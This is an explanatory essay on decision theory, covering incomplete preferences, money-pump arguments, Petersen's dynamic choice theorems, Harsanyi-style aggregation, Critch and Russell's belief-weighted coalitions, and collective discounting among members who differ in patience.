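David and John veto any swap that immediately makes them worse off, regardless of what it might lead to later, yet they sign the contract only for the sake of later swaps. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is odd. They point out that a system's preferences may be short-sighted even if whatever shaped them was not. A designer, or a process such as evolution, might adjust a short-sighted trader's preferences because of the results those preferences produce.

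They also suggest making the members far-sighted throughout. The members would then value each pizza partly for what the committee might later trade it for. If nearby vegetarians will trade sausage for mushroom, mushroom is worth a lot to David and John, though neither much wants to eat it. Its value falls as the time for trading runs out, or if they learn there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would therefore have to specify a policy for different times and circumstances.

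Far-sighted members would still need a contract. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, and both members know that an offer of anchovy is coming, followed by an offer of pepperoni. John would accept anchovy if he could count on getting pepperoni next. But once the committee has anchovy, David does best by vetoing the pepperoni. John foresees this and vetoes the anchovy, so they keep the mushroom pizza, even though both prefer pepperoni.

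The members also have to agree about which offers are likely. In the example with one offer left, suppose John thinks the probability of going from anchovy to pepperoni is only 0.1, while David still thinks it is 0.6. Let p be the probability that John gives up his veto and q the probability that David gives up his. By their own estimates, they expect to gain

- David: 0.4p − 0.6q
- John: 0.2q − 0.2p

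David gains only if q is less than two-thirds of p, and John gains only if q is greater than p, so no such contract appeals to both. They might still agree if they add a side bet in which David compensates John if pepperoni offers turn out to be rare. David considers that unlikely, so he expects to lose little by making the promise, while John considers it valuable. Wentworth and Lorell mention bets and insurance as possible remedies, but they leave the case of different beliefs unsolved.

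If one of the two swaps can never happen, the members have nothing to trade. A reader gave the example of two people, each of whom would veto his own death even if it let the other live. Because death is irreversible, no later swap can compensate whoever gives up his veto.

A contract must also be easy to make and enforce. A gain of 0.05 may not be worth an evening's negotiation, and David will want to break his promise as soon as he has his anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell apply their argument to markets, which most economists believe have no representative agent. They ask these economists "why ain't you rich yet?", since a third party could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Perhaps some people could get rich this way, but the gains may be smaller than the cost of finding the traders, explaining the contract and enforcing it.

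Another reader raised the problem of private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. Each has a reason to misstate that value to get a better price. Private information is less of a problem for the randomised contract than for an ordinary sale, because the contract keeps anchovy equally likely. John doesn't need to know how much David likes anchovy, only that David prefers pepperoni to mushroom. But the members could still bluff about which offers they expect, or hold out for a contract that gives them more of the gain.

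Finally, a member may care about the contract itself. David may dislike settling dinner with a die, or value having a veto even when he doesn't use it. If he dislikes the die by more than 0.05, he is better off without the randomised contract, so refusing to sign it isn't a failure to bargain.

### Is the veto rule to blame?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley had already criticised the idea that agents must maximise a utility function or else lose something they could have kept. He had also proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps between being shut down at different times, so that they would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. This proposal prompted Wentworth and Lorell to write up their argument. Thornley replied that their committee loses out because of its short-sighted veto rule, not its preferential gaps.

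Suppose Mira has the school's offer. She can exchange it for the orchestra's, and if she does, she can then exchange that for an improved offer from the school, worth £100 a year more. Under the veto rule she refuses the first exchange because she doesn't prefer the orchestra, so she keeps the original school offer when she could have had the improved one. This is called a single-sweetening money pump, although Mira only misses a gain and doesn't lose money.

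In the single-souring version, the second exchange leads back to the school, but at £100 a year less than at first. The veto rule prevents this loss, but an agent that gives up the rule needs another way to prevent the loss.

Under Thornley's rule for the souring case, Mira must refuse any option worse than one she turned down earlier. Once she has given up the original school offer for the orchestra's, she can't accept the school at a lower salary. In the sweetening case, she must also look ahead. If she will be able to get the improved school offer, she mustn't settle for the original one. She therefore exchanges it for the orchestra's offer, and may then keep that or take the improved school offer.

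Both instructions follow from a more general rule, which Thornley calls Caprice. It applies to an agent whose incomplete preferences consist of several utility functions, like the members of a veto committee. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to every function and better according to at least one. It may choose any remaining sequence. Mira can follow this rule without ranking the orchestra against the school.

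Wentworth objected that Mira may not know which exchanges will be available. Thornley answered that she can assign probabilities to later offers. If she has a one-half chance of being offered the improved school after the first exchange, and would accept it, the exchange gives her an even chance of the improved school or the orchestra. She may not rank that gamble against the original school offer, in which case she can reasonably refuse the exchange.

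One reader found this unsatisfactory. If the improved offer would have come, refusing the exchange leaves Mira at the same school with less money. If it would not have come, refusing leaves her with the school instead of the orchestra, and she prefers neither. So the exchange is sometimes better and never worse, which seems to be a reason to make it.

Thornley showed that this principle leads in a circle. Consider two gambles on the same coin toss:

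| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Orchestra, £100 less | School, £100 more |
| Gamble 2 | School, £100 less | Orchestra, £100 more |

Suppose Mira's gaps remain after changes of £100 in either direction. The principle implies that she should prefer the orchestra at its original salary to gamble 1, because the orchestra is better on heads and unranked on tails. It also implies, for the same reason, that she should prefer gamble 1 to the school, the school to gamble 2, and gamble 2 to the orchestra. Someone who thinks preferences ought to be complete might blame the gaps, rather than the principle, for this circle. But someone who accepts gaps can't also accept the principle, so the reader's objection doesn't show that Mira must make the exchange.

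Thornley also pointed out that an agent that can't foresee the improved offer has no reason to change its preferences. It misses a gain only in the way that someone does by not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win. An agent that can foresee the offer can plan for it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works best when a designer with foresight is building a trader that lacks it, and that designer might have other reasons to keep the gaps in its preferences.

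### Petersen's result

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this reply into a set of theorems. It calls an agent invulnerable if the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, judged by its own preferences. The agent faces a decision tree that branches at its choices and at chance events. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach.

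Petersen assumes only that an agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. If the agent finds x₁ at least as good as x₂, x₂ at least as good as x₃, and so on down to xₙ, it must not strictly prefer xₙ to x₁. Its preferences need not be complete or even transitive.

His rule is Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent first eliminates every plan that is worse than another available plan. It then eliminates any remaining plan that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this until it can eliminate no more. The remaining plans are acceptable for now. Among these, the agent avoids any plan that was less choiceworthy at an earlier point than another plan that is still acceptable.

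In Mira's souring case, the reduced school offer is unacceptable at the start because the original school offer is better. After she switches to the orchestra, the original offer is gone and no remaining option is better than the reduced offer, so the reduced offer becomes acceptable. She still keeps the orchestra, because it was acceptable at the start and the reduced offer was not. She uses past acceptability only to choose among plans that are acceptable now, so it never makes her act against a strict preference.

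When the agent knows the tree, Petersen proves that this rule always leads to an outcome that was acceptable at the start. This holds whether the agent keeps choosing the plan that looks best from where it stands or works backwards from its final choices. If the tree includes chance events, only the first method needs the extra assumption that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proofs also assume that the agent's underlying preferences stay the same and that it has definite probabilities. The journal *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

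Petersen's theorems refute the claim that every agent with strongly incomplete preferences must miss sure gains, but they don't show that such an agent will keep behaving as if its preferences were incomplete.

### Does planning fill the gaps?

Petersen considers the worry that an agent following his rule might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He distinguishes what the agent may choose, what it must choose and what it actually chooses. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this doesn't mean it had to choose the hay.

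Wentworth replied that this moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Someone who wants to know how the agent will behave may not care that it could have picked a different plan.

Petersen answered that the chosen plan is a poor guide to other choices. Suppose Mira takes the orchestra over the school with an extra £100. An observer might infer that she prefers the orchestra or is indifferent. Either inference implies that she would never choose that school offer over the orchestra with an extra £100. But she might, because she ranks neither option above the other. Both men have a point, since a complete ranking can describe Mira's conduct within one plan but may fail to predict what she does in a new decision.

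The rule can fill gaps in an agent's preferences when an option arises that the agent had never considered. Suppose Mira turns down the school for the orchestra, believing the matter is closed. The school then repeats its offer at £100 less. She doesn't rank the reduced offer against the orchestra, but the rule requires her to refuse it because she could have had the original offer. An observer would see her reliably choose the orchestra over the reduced offer, as if she preferred the orchestra.

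Petersen proves some limits on this effect for trees without chance. If the new opportunities lead only to outcomes already available, the rule fills no gaps. If they bring new outcomes and the agent's preferences are transitive, its choice stays open among options it doesn't rank against each other, provided it prefers no other option to any of them. He also shows that if the agent ranks every pair of options within a class but no pair across classes, its choice among the best options of the different classes always stays open.

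This last result doesn't cover many ordinary gaps, because the options don't divide into separate classes. An extra £100 from the school doesn't settle Mira's choice, but an extra £30,000 might. She would then prefer the improved offer to both the original offer and the orchestra, but still not rank those two against each other. David's and John's pizzas don't divide into separate classes either, because sausage is better than both mushroom and anchovy.

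### Gains for the members and gains for the whole

Petersen asked for an example in which the agent itself, rather than its negotiating members, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would do under his rule. Wentworth suspected that an agent with incomplete preferences would commit to whatever its members would have agreed to, but said he had never worked through the mathematics.

Compared with the short-sighted veto rule, the randomised contract benefits the committee as a whole as well as its members. It makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, and changes nothing else. An agent with the committee's ranking should want that even if it has no members, provided it accepts stochastic dominance, the principle of preferring a gamble that shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defends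 this principle for agents with gaps in their preferences.

The contract without the die is harder to judge. With three offers, it raises both members' expected utility but cuts the chance of anchovy from 9 in 64 to 7 in 64. To determine whether the higher chance of pepperoni makes up for this, we need the members' utilities as well as the committee's ranking of the pizzas, but an agent with gaps in its preferences and no members may not have such utilities.

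Even with the numbers, it isn't obvious that a gamble that benefits every member on average benefits the whole committee. For the original pizza committee, an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom was worth 0.5 to each member. Suppose it could also have a pizza with a little of both toppings, worth 0.4 to each. Both members prefer the gamble. But the committee doesn't prefer either possible result of the gamble to the mixed pizza, because each result is worth 0 to one member. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that would rule out preferring the gamble here. It allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if the agent prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the axiom conflicts with independence, and it suggests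 giving up independence. An agent that followed this suggestion might decline a bargain that all its supposed members wanted.

When the agent knows which offers are coming, the agent as a whole gains nothing from the contract beyond what Thornley's rule already gives it. An agent without members that has anchovy and is offered pepperoni has no reason to refuse, so it can carry out its plan, whereas David does have a reason to refuse. Real members therefore need a binding agreement to do what a single agent with the same ranking could do by planning. The case for a contract is strongest for companies and other groups of people, and weaker for a mind that merely has preferential gaps.

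Members could also sign a contract that doesn't merge them into one utility function. David and John could agree to require unanimity for whole plans rather than for each swap, and to stick to the plan they choose. They would then get every sure gain without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

Uncertainty brings back some of the pressure to merge. Suppose Mira has two utility functions. The first gives the school 10, the improved school 11 and the orchestra 0. The second gives them 0, 1 and 10. She has the school's offer, and if she exchanges it for the orchestra's, the improved school offer will follow with probability one half. Her three plans are worth

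| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the school | 10 | 0 |
| Exchange, then keep the orchestra | 0 | 10 |
| Exchange, then take the improved school if it comes | 5.5 | 5.5 |

No plan is worse than another on both functions, so she may choose any of them. But if she picks between the first two by tossing a coin, her expected result is 5 on both functions, while the third plan gives 5.5 on both. To avoid such losses, she must evaluate her coin tosses as plans too.

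If an agent considers every randomised plan and picks one that no other plan beats on all of the agent's utility functions, that plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions. Mira's third plan is best if both functions have equal weight. In the case with three pizza offers, the randomised contract is best if David's utilities have twice the weight of John's. Anchovy is then worth 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and pepperoni 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, so a single agent with these weights would be indifferent between them and could choose by rolling a die. With equal weights, pepperoni is worth 5 and anchovy 4, and the best plan is the contract without the die.

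So if David and John can randomise, bind themselves to a contract and agree about which offers are likely, their best contracts produce the same results as a single agent with one utility function would. When they bargain over the die, they are in effect bargaining over the weights in that function. Fixed weights suit them only because they expect the same offers. If they expected different offers, each might accept less weight in the circumstances he thought unlikely in return for more in those he expected.

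## Agreed weights that shift with prediction and patience

David and John could agree on fixed weights because they expected the same offers and neither cared when dinner came. In many coalitions, members differ in their predictions or their patience. A company's directors may disagree about next year's demand, or one parent may want to save while the other wants to spend. In such cases, applying the same weights anew to each decision can leave every member worse off than a rule that lets the weights change.

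### When one set of weights is enough

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the basic result about weights. Suppose that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the coalition does so too. Suppose also that the coalition is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the coalition's expected utility for any lottery p is

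U(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' expected utilities, a₁ to aₙ are their weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

These conditions alone allow a negative weight, so the coalition could count a member's gain as a loss. Suzuki's *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem* states a version that excludes this by requiring the coalition to prefer p to q whenever no member finds p worse and at least one finds it better. Every weight is then positive.

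The pizza committee shows why the members' utilities add up. An even chance of both toppings or plain cheese is worth 0.5 to each member, and so is an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom. Both members are indifferent between these gambles, so the coalition must be too. If it gives cheese a utility of 0, it must value a pizza with both toppings at the sum of its values for pepperoni alone and mushroom alone. We can find the weights from one more choice. If the coalition is indifferent between pepperoni for certain and an even chance of mushroom or cheese, the mushroom fan has twice the pepperoni fan's weight.

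The theorem applies only if the coalition itself follows expected utility theory. It doesn't cover the two-stage committee that preferred a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom to either pizza for certain, because that committee breaks the independence axiom.

Preferential gaps are less of an obstacle. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, generalised the theorem to members and societies whose preferences are each represented by a set of utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, added a principle for cases where some members reserve judgement. They showed that if we pick any one utility function from each member's set, society has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked, so the coalition has many weighted sums instead of the single one in Harsanyi's theorem.

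Some critics, such as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, object to modeling coalitions as weighted sums at all. A more immediate problem is that Harsanyi assumes everyone agrees on the odds in his lotteries.

### Betting the cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked what happens when the members disagree about the odds. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows the other's opinion, but neither changes their mind. They must instruct the robot before anyone sees the cake.

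They could tell it to split the cake evenly, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each of them then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

so both prefer the second instruction. It amounts to a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake.

No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can offer them both 27. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Once the cake is on the table, the robot's three options are worth

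- whole cake to Alice: 30r
- half each: 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20
- whole cake to Bob: 30(1 − r)

The colour doesn't appear in any of these. If r is above 2/3, the robot always gives Alice the whole cake. If r is below 1/3, it gives Bob the whole cake, and between those values it splits the cake. Ties occur only at exactly 1/3 and 2/3, where the robot could use the colour to choose. But at 1/3 the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20. At 2/3, the same is true of Bob. Whatever the weights, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

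The bet does maximise a weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob expect before they see the cake. 90% of Alice's expected utility depends on what the robot does with a red cake, but only 10% of Bob's does. So if they start with equal weights, the robot should weight Alice's utility at 0.9 and Bob's at 0.1 when the cake is red, and the reverse when it is green.

| | Whole cake to Alice | Half each | Whole cake to Bob |
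|---|---|---|---|
| Red cake | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green cake | 3 | 20 | 27 |

A single observation has moved the weights from 50/50 to 90/10. The starting weights hardly matter in this example, because the robot will carry out the same bet as long as Alice starts with between 18% and 82% of the total.

The weights can also move without any visible effect. Suppose Alice and Bob are each only 60% sure of their colours. The bet is then worth 18 to each, so they prefer to split. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 1.5 times Bob's, but the robot still splits the cake because it gives her all of it only if the ratio is above 2. If a new cake arrives every day and they remain 60% sure of their colours each time, a second red cake raises the ratio to 2.25, and Alice gets all of it. Someone watching the robot would see it favour Alice only on the second day, although her weight had already risen on the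 first.

### The general rule

A policy specifies what the robot will do after every possible series of observations. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one member without being worse for another. Critch and Russell proved that under a Pareto-optimal policy, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

w_A · P_A(observations) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(observations) · E_B[U_B]

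Here w_A is Alice's starting weight, and P_A(observations) is the probability she initially gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given the actions it took. E_A[U_A] is the utility she would expect from the action if she had seen what the robot has seen. Bob's terms are defined the same way. The rule extends to any number of members.

So the robot judges each member's interests by that member's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to members whose beliefs better predicted its observations. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the ratio of their weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

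The proof adds little to the reasoning about the cake. Because the robot can randomise between policies, any mixture of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is also achievable. So, as with Mira's randomised plans, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities the members expect at the start. Writing each member's expected utility as a sum over the possible observations gives the rule.

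The weights change by the same arithmetic as probabilities under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) offers two interpretations, one of which is that the machine settles bets. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, both should be happy for the machine to favour Alice if they appear and Bob if they don't. Alice's weight relative to Bob's would be multiplied by 4.5 in the first case and divided by 8 in the second.

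Critch's other interpretation treats the weights as degrees of belief about which member is right, both about how the world works and about what is worth wanting. He admits that this mixes up two kinds of question. But he suggests that if a person's mind contains several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, a shift of weight towards one of them might feel like finding the answer to a moral question. This is speculation about people, not a consequence of the theorem, but it describes how someone might experience an agreed shift without noticing any agreement.

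Alice and Bob both accept the rule because each expects to gain from it. In the original example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her share of the weight will rise from 50% to 90%, and a 10% chance that it will fall to 10%, so her expected share is 82%. Bob also expects 82%, but they can't both be right because their shares must add up to 100%.

### Whether a coalition should take such bets

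Whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives one person a whole cake worth 30, while splitting the cake would give the two people 40 in total. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from the bet, so she would consider it worse for both of them than splitting. The bet looks attractive only if we judge Alice's prospects by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's.

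One response, from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, is to respect unanimous preferences only when they don't rest on conflicting beliefs. They showed that, under an adapted version of Harsanyi's condition, society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. A robot with equal weights on its members' utilities and on their beliefs would think red and green equally likely and would split the cake. Observations would still move it towards the beliefs of the better predictor, but they would not change how much it cared about each member.

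Whether the weights on utilities should move therefore depends on whether the coalition should give its members what they all want even when their reasons contradict each other. If Alice and Bob are two people deciding whether to share a robot, there is a good case that it should, since both would find a robot that refused the bet less attractive than one that accepted it. Critch and Russell were concerned with this kind of decision, and hoped that nations might be more willing to share a powerful AI system, and less inclined to race each other to build one, if the shared system served each nation well by that nation's own judgment. The case is weaker for the parts of a single mind, because they can't choose to have separate agents instead of sharing one.

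The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob's confidence might make Alice wonder what he has seen that she hasn't. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. He also notes that members may gain by misrepresenting their beliefs or their alternatives, and that Pareto optimality doesn't determine how much weight each member should start with. For example, a robot that served only Alice would be Pareto-optimal, but Bob would have no reason to help pay for it.

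### Unequal patience

Members who make the same predictions may still differ in patience. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 per day and Ben's is 0.5. Both discount exponentially, so neither ever reverses a preference. They can share a treat worth 10 to each of them today, or wait a day for one worth 13 to each, and they choose by adding up their discounted utilities with equal weights. Today's treat is worth 10 + 10 = 20 in total, and tomorrow's is worth 13 × 0.9 + 13 × 0.5 = 18.2, so they take today's.

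The first three columns of the table show how the comparison changes if they consider the same choice further in advance.

| Days until the smaller treat | Total value of the 10 | Total value of the 13, a day later | Ana's share of the weight by then, if they keep to the first day's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 76% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 91% |
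| 10 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 99.7% |

The couple plan to turn down the 10 in four days and wait for the 13. But if they give each other equal weight again on the fourth day, they will be back in the first row and will take the 10. Neither of them will have changed their mind, since Ana wanted the 13 all along and Ben wanted the 10. Four days ahead, the choice matters much less to Ben than to Ana, so they follow her preference. Once the 10 is immediate, the choice matters to both of them.

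If they keep to the original plan instead, the weights must change. Discounted to the first day, Ana's utility on day four counts at 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and Ben's at 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so Ana has 91% of the total weight. With those weights, the 13 is worth 11.2 on day four, so they wait for it.

For this one choice, neither outcome is better for both of them, but trades between dates can benefit both, which gives them a reason to let the weights shift. Suppose Ana and Ben will each get 10 today and 10 on day four, and can divide both amounts as they like. Today, Ben values his later 10 at only 0.6, while Ana would value it at 6.6. If he gives it to her in return for 3 of hers today, the total value of his payments to him rises from 10.6 to 13, and the total value of hers to her rises from 16.6 to 20.1. Ana then gets all 20 on day four. A rule that they must always divide the day's money equally would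 prevent this trade, even though both want it.

### Must such a group be inconsistent?

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, gave an example much like Ana and Ben's and proved a general result about groups that share a stream of rewards. The published version (2015) states that if the members differ at all in patience, every method of combining their utility functions is time-inconsistent, dictatorial or inefficient. A dictatorial method follows only one member's preferences, and an inefficient one sometimes goes against what all the members want.

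It might seem that Ana and Ben could avoid the problem by adopting a compromise discount factor, such as 0.7. But suppose someone offers to add 47 to what they both get today, take 140 from what they both get tomorrow, and add 100 the day after. The three changes are worth

- to Ben: 47 − 140 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.25 = 2
- to Ana: 47 − 140 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.81 = 2
- at the compromise factor: 47 − 140 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.49 = −2

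Ben likes the money today and Ana likes the money on the third day, so both want to accept, but under the compromise discount factor they should refuse. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv use offers like this to rule out every discount factor except the members' own.

Voting doesn't help either, because it can produce a Condorcet cycle even when all voters discount exponentially and differ only in patience. In their example, three voters have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. They can leave a stream of equal rewards unchanged, change the first three rewards by +1, −6 and +6, or change them by +2, −6 and +3. Majorities prefer the second option to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

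However, Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the theorem doesn't show that groups must abandon their plans. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity and time-invariance, two properties that Halevy's experiment distinguished from time consistency. A group that gives up both can still carry out its plans.

Millner and Heal proved that if the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities, it keeps to its plans exactly when each member's weight on day t is proportional to

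wᵢ · dᵢᵗ

where wᵢ is the member's starting weight and dᵢ her discount factor. Constant weights make the group time-invariant but lead to reversals. Equal weights that turn into 91% for Ana by day four are an instance of the formula.

They imagine twin sisters, one patient and one impatient, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner gives each sister half. Ten years later, the impatient sister has spent most of her share. A planner with constant weights would still give the sisters equal claims, so it would take money from the frugal one to make their wealth equal again. Most people would find this unfair, and the frugal sister would have had little reason to save if she had expected it.

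Constant weights seem more natural when new members keep replacing the group's old ones. If a country discovers oil, each generation will decide how much to extract by weighing the opinions of the people then alive. Nobody in a later generation agreed to the first generation's plan or consumed its early benefits.

Real households seem to behave more like the twins than like the generations. According to Millner and Heal, Adams and colleagues found in 2014 that much household spending fit a model in which members have different discount factors and their weights change over time, while a model with a single joint discount factor and fixed weights did not fit. Adams and colleagues had interpreted this as evidence that households are inconsistent. Millner and Heal point out that households that keep to their plans would be expected to show the same pattern.

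### What the laboratory planners did

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. They asked 60 subjects to make 38 choices that determined other participants' pay. They assigned a discount factor to each member of an imaginary group of three and showed subjects what each option would be worth to each member after discounting, so nobody actually waited for money.

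In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same amount whichever payment was chosen. The first choice was between 105 now and 160 one period later. The earlier payment was worth 105 to each of the two members, a total of 210, while the later one was worth 32 and 144, a total of 176. The second choice delayed both payments by one period. This made the earlier payment worth 21 and 95, a total of 116, and the later one worth 6 and 130, a total of 136. More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second.

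Across all these choices, three quarters of the subjects were more impatient about immediate payments than about delayed ones, and only one was consistent. About a third acted as if they were only maximising the total, while the rest also seemed to dislike inequality.

The experiment is good evidence that people who try to be fair to members with different discount factors will make non-stationary choices. But as Millner and Heal point out, the subjects never had to choose again after the first period, so the experiment doesn't show that they would abandon a plan.

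### A hyperbola made of exponential curves

A group of exponential discounters can look exactly like one of Ainslie's hyperbolic discounters. Suppose a very large group has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every member has equal weight. The average value that the group puts on a reward of 1 after t days is

∫₀¹ xᵗ dx = 1/(1 + t)

so the reward is worth a half after one day, a third after two and a quarter after three. As Jackson and Yariv note, this is a hyperbola. It is Mazur's formula with k equal to 1.

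Other values of k require other weights. Rosa's k was 0.5, and the average matches her curve if each member's weight is proportional to its discount factor, so that a member with a factor of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with a factor of 0.4. The average is then 2/(2 + t), which equals 1/(1 + 0.5t).

Jackson and Yariv conclude in an abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, that a decision maker with several "personalities" that differ in patience must be time-inconsistent. This offers a different explanation of the reversals Ainslie studied. Rosa's conflict might be between coexisting members, each time-consistent, rather than between her successive selves.

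If Rosa is such a coalition, though, its members don't keep to their original agreement. If they did, the patient members' share of the weight would grow every day. After ten days her k would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.08, and she would value £100 in three days' time at £80, so an immediate £50 would no longer tempt her. People who give in to temptation don't usually stop being tempted within two weeks. A mind made of exponential discounters would have to restore its original weights before each choice, as the twins' meddling planner did. But there is no obvious day on which the parts of a mind would have agreed on those weights, as there is for a family that makes a plan.

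### Survival in the long run

Prediction and patience can move the weights at the same time. Suppose each member's utility is the sum of her discounted utilities on each day, and the members choose a Pareto-optimal policy at the start. What member i gets on day t, after a particular series of observations, then counts in the original sum in proportion to

wᵢ · dᵢᵗ · Pᵢ(observations)

The first factor is the member's starting weight. The second shrinks faster the more impatient she is, and the third shrinks faster the worse she predicts. A member can make up for being less patient by predicting better.

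Asha and Bruno, the two investors, can illustrate this. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, independently of the weather before. Asha knows this, but Bruno always thinks rain is as likely as not. Bruno is more patient, with a daily discount factor of 0.95 against her 0.9. Over ten days with the typical eight days of rain, the weights are multiplied by

- Asha: 0.9¹⁰ × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0023
- Bruno: 0.95¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

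So Asha's weight relative to his quadruples about every ten days. If they start as equals, she typically has 80% of the weight after ten days and more than 98% after thirty. If her discount factor were about 0.78, neither would tend to gain weight over the other. At 0.75, her impatience would outweigh her knowledge, and her relative weight would fall by about a third every ten days.

In a market, a falling weight means falling consumption. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies economies with many consumers and proves that, in any Pareto-optimal allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. The result applies to complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, because such markets produce Pareto-optimal allocations. Asha and Bruno's market would be complete if they could bet on each day's rain.

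As Bruno's relative weight goes to zero, so does his consumption, even if he needs the money more or dislikes risk more than Asha, provided that both are averse to risk and the total consumed each day stays within fixed limits. A Pareto-optimal allocation must equalise their weighted marginal utilities, the extra utility each gets from one more pound multiplied by his or her weight. Bruno's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit compared with Asha's as his relative weight shrinks. Hers can't fall to zero, because there is only so much for her to consume, so his must grow without limit, which can happen only if his consumption falls towards zero. His attitude to risk affects only how quickly this happens.

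Bruno could do much better by learning. Suppose he is as patient as Asha, starts out thinking every frequency of rain equally likely, and revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a typical run, Asha's weight relative to his rises by a factor of about 3 in the first ten days, 10 in the first hundred and 32 in the first thousand. If he had kept to his even odds, it would have risen by a factor of more than a hundred million in the first hundred days. Bruno's relative weight still falls towards zero, because he never recovers what he lost while he was learning. Blume and Easley showed that, other things being equal, consumers do better in the market if they learn in this way and their initial beliefs allowed for the truth, and that among these consumers, those with fewer unknown quantities to learn about do better.

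These conclusions may fail when markets are incomplete. If Asha has no way to bet on rain, she can't profit from predicting it, and tastes can then affect who survives. Blume and Easley later showed that even in complete markets, the conditions for survival in their earlier work are necessary but not sufficient. The example in which Bruno learns suggests how this might happen, since his predictions become as good as Asha's but his weight still goes to zero.

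How far the weights shift also depends on how long the coalition lasts. They shift against Bruno by a factor of four every ten days, so he is nearly powerless within a couple of months. But the weights may never shift much in a coalition that lasts only a week, or whose members are about equally patient and well informed.

### Has the coalition changed its goals?

The coalition hasn't changed if we judge it by its policy. Alice and Bob's robot carries out one plan from beginning to end, and Ana and Ben can do the same. Millner and Heal prove that their moving weights are equivalent to fixed weights on lifetime utility measured from the first day. The robot likewise always maximises a fixed weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expected at the start. The weights seem to move only if we restate the plan in terms of what each member stands to gain from now on.

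But the restatement is more than bookkeeping, because it describes what the coalition would choose if someone made it a new offer today. On the first day, Ana and Ben choose 10 now over 13 tomorrow, but on the fourth day they choose to wait for the 13. A second couple with the same tastes who made their plan only that morning would still take the 10. Anyone dealing with the two couples would have to treat them as having different preferences.

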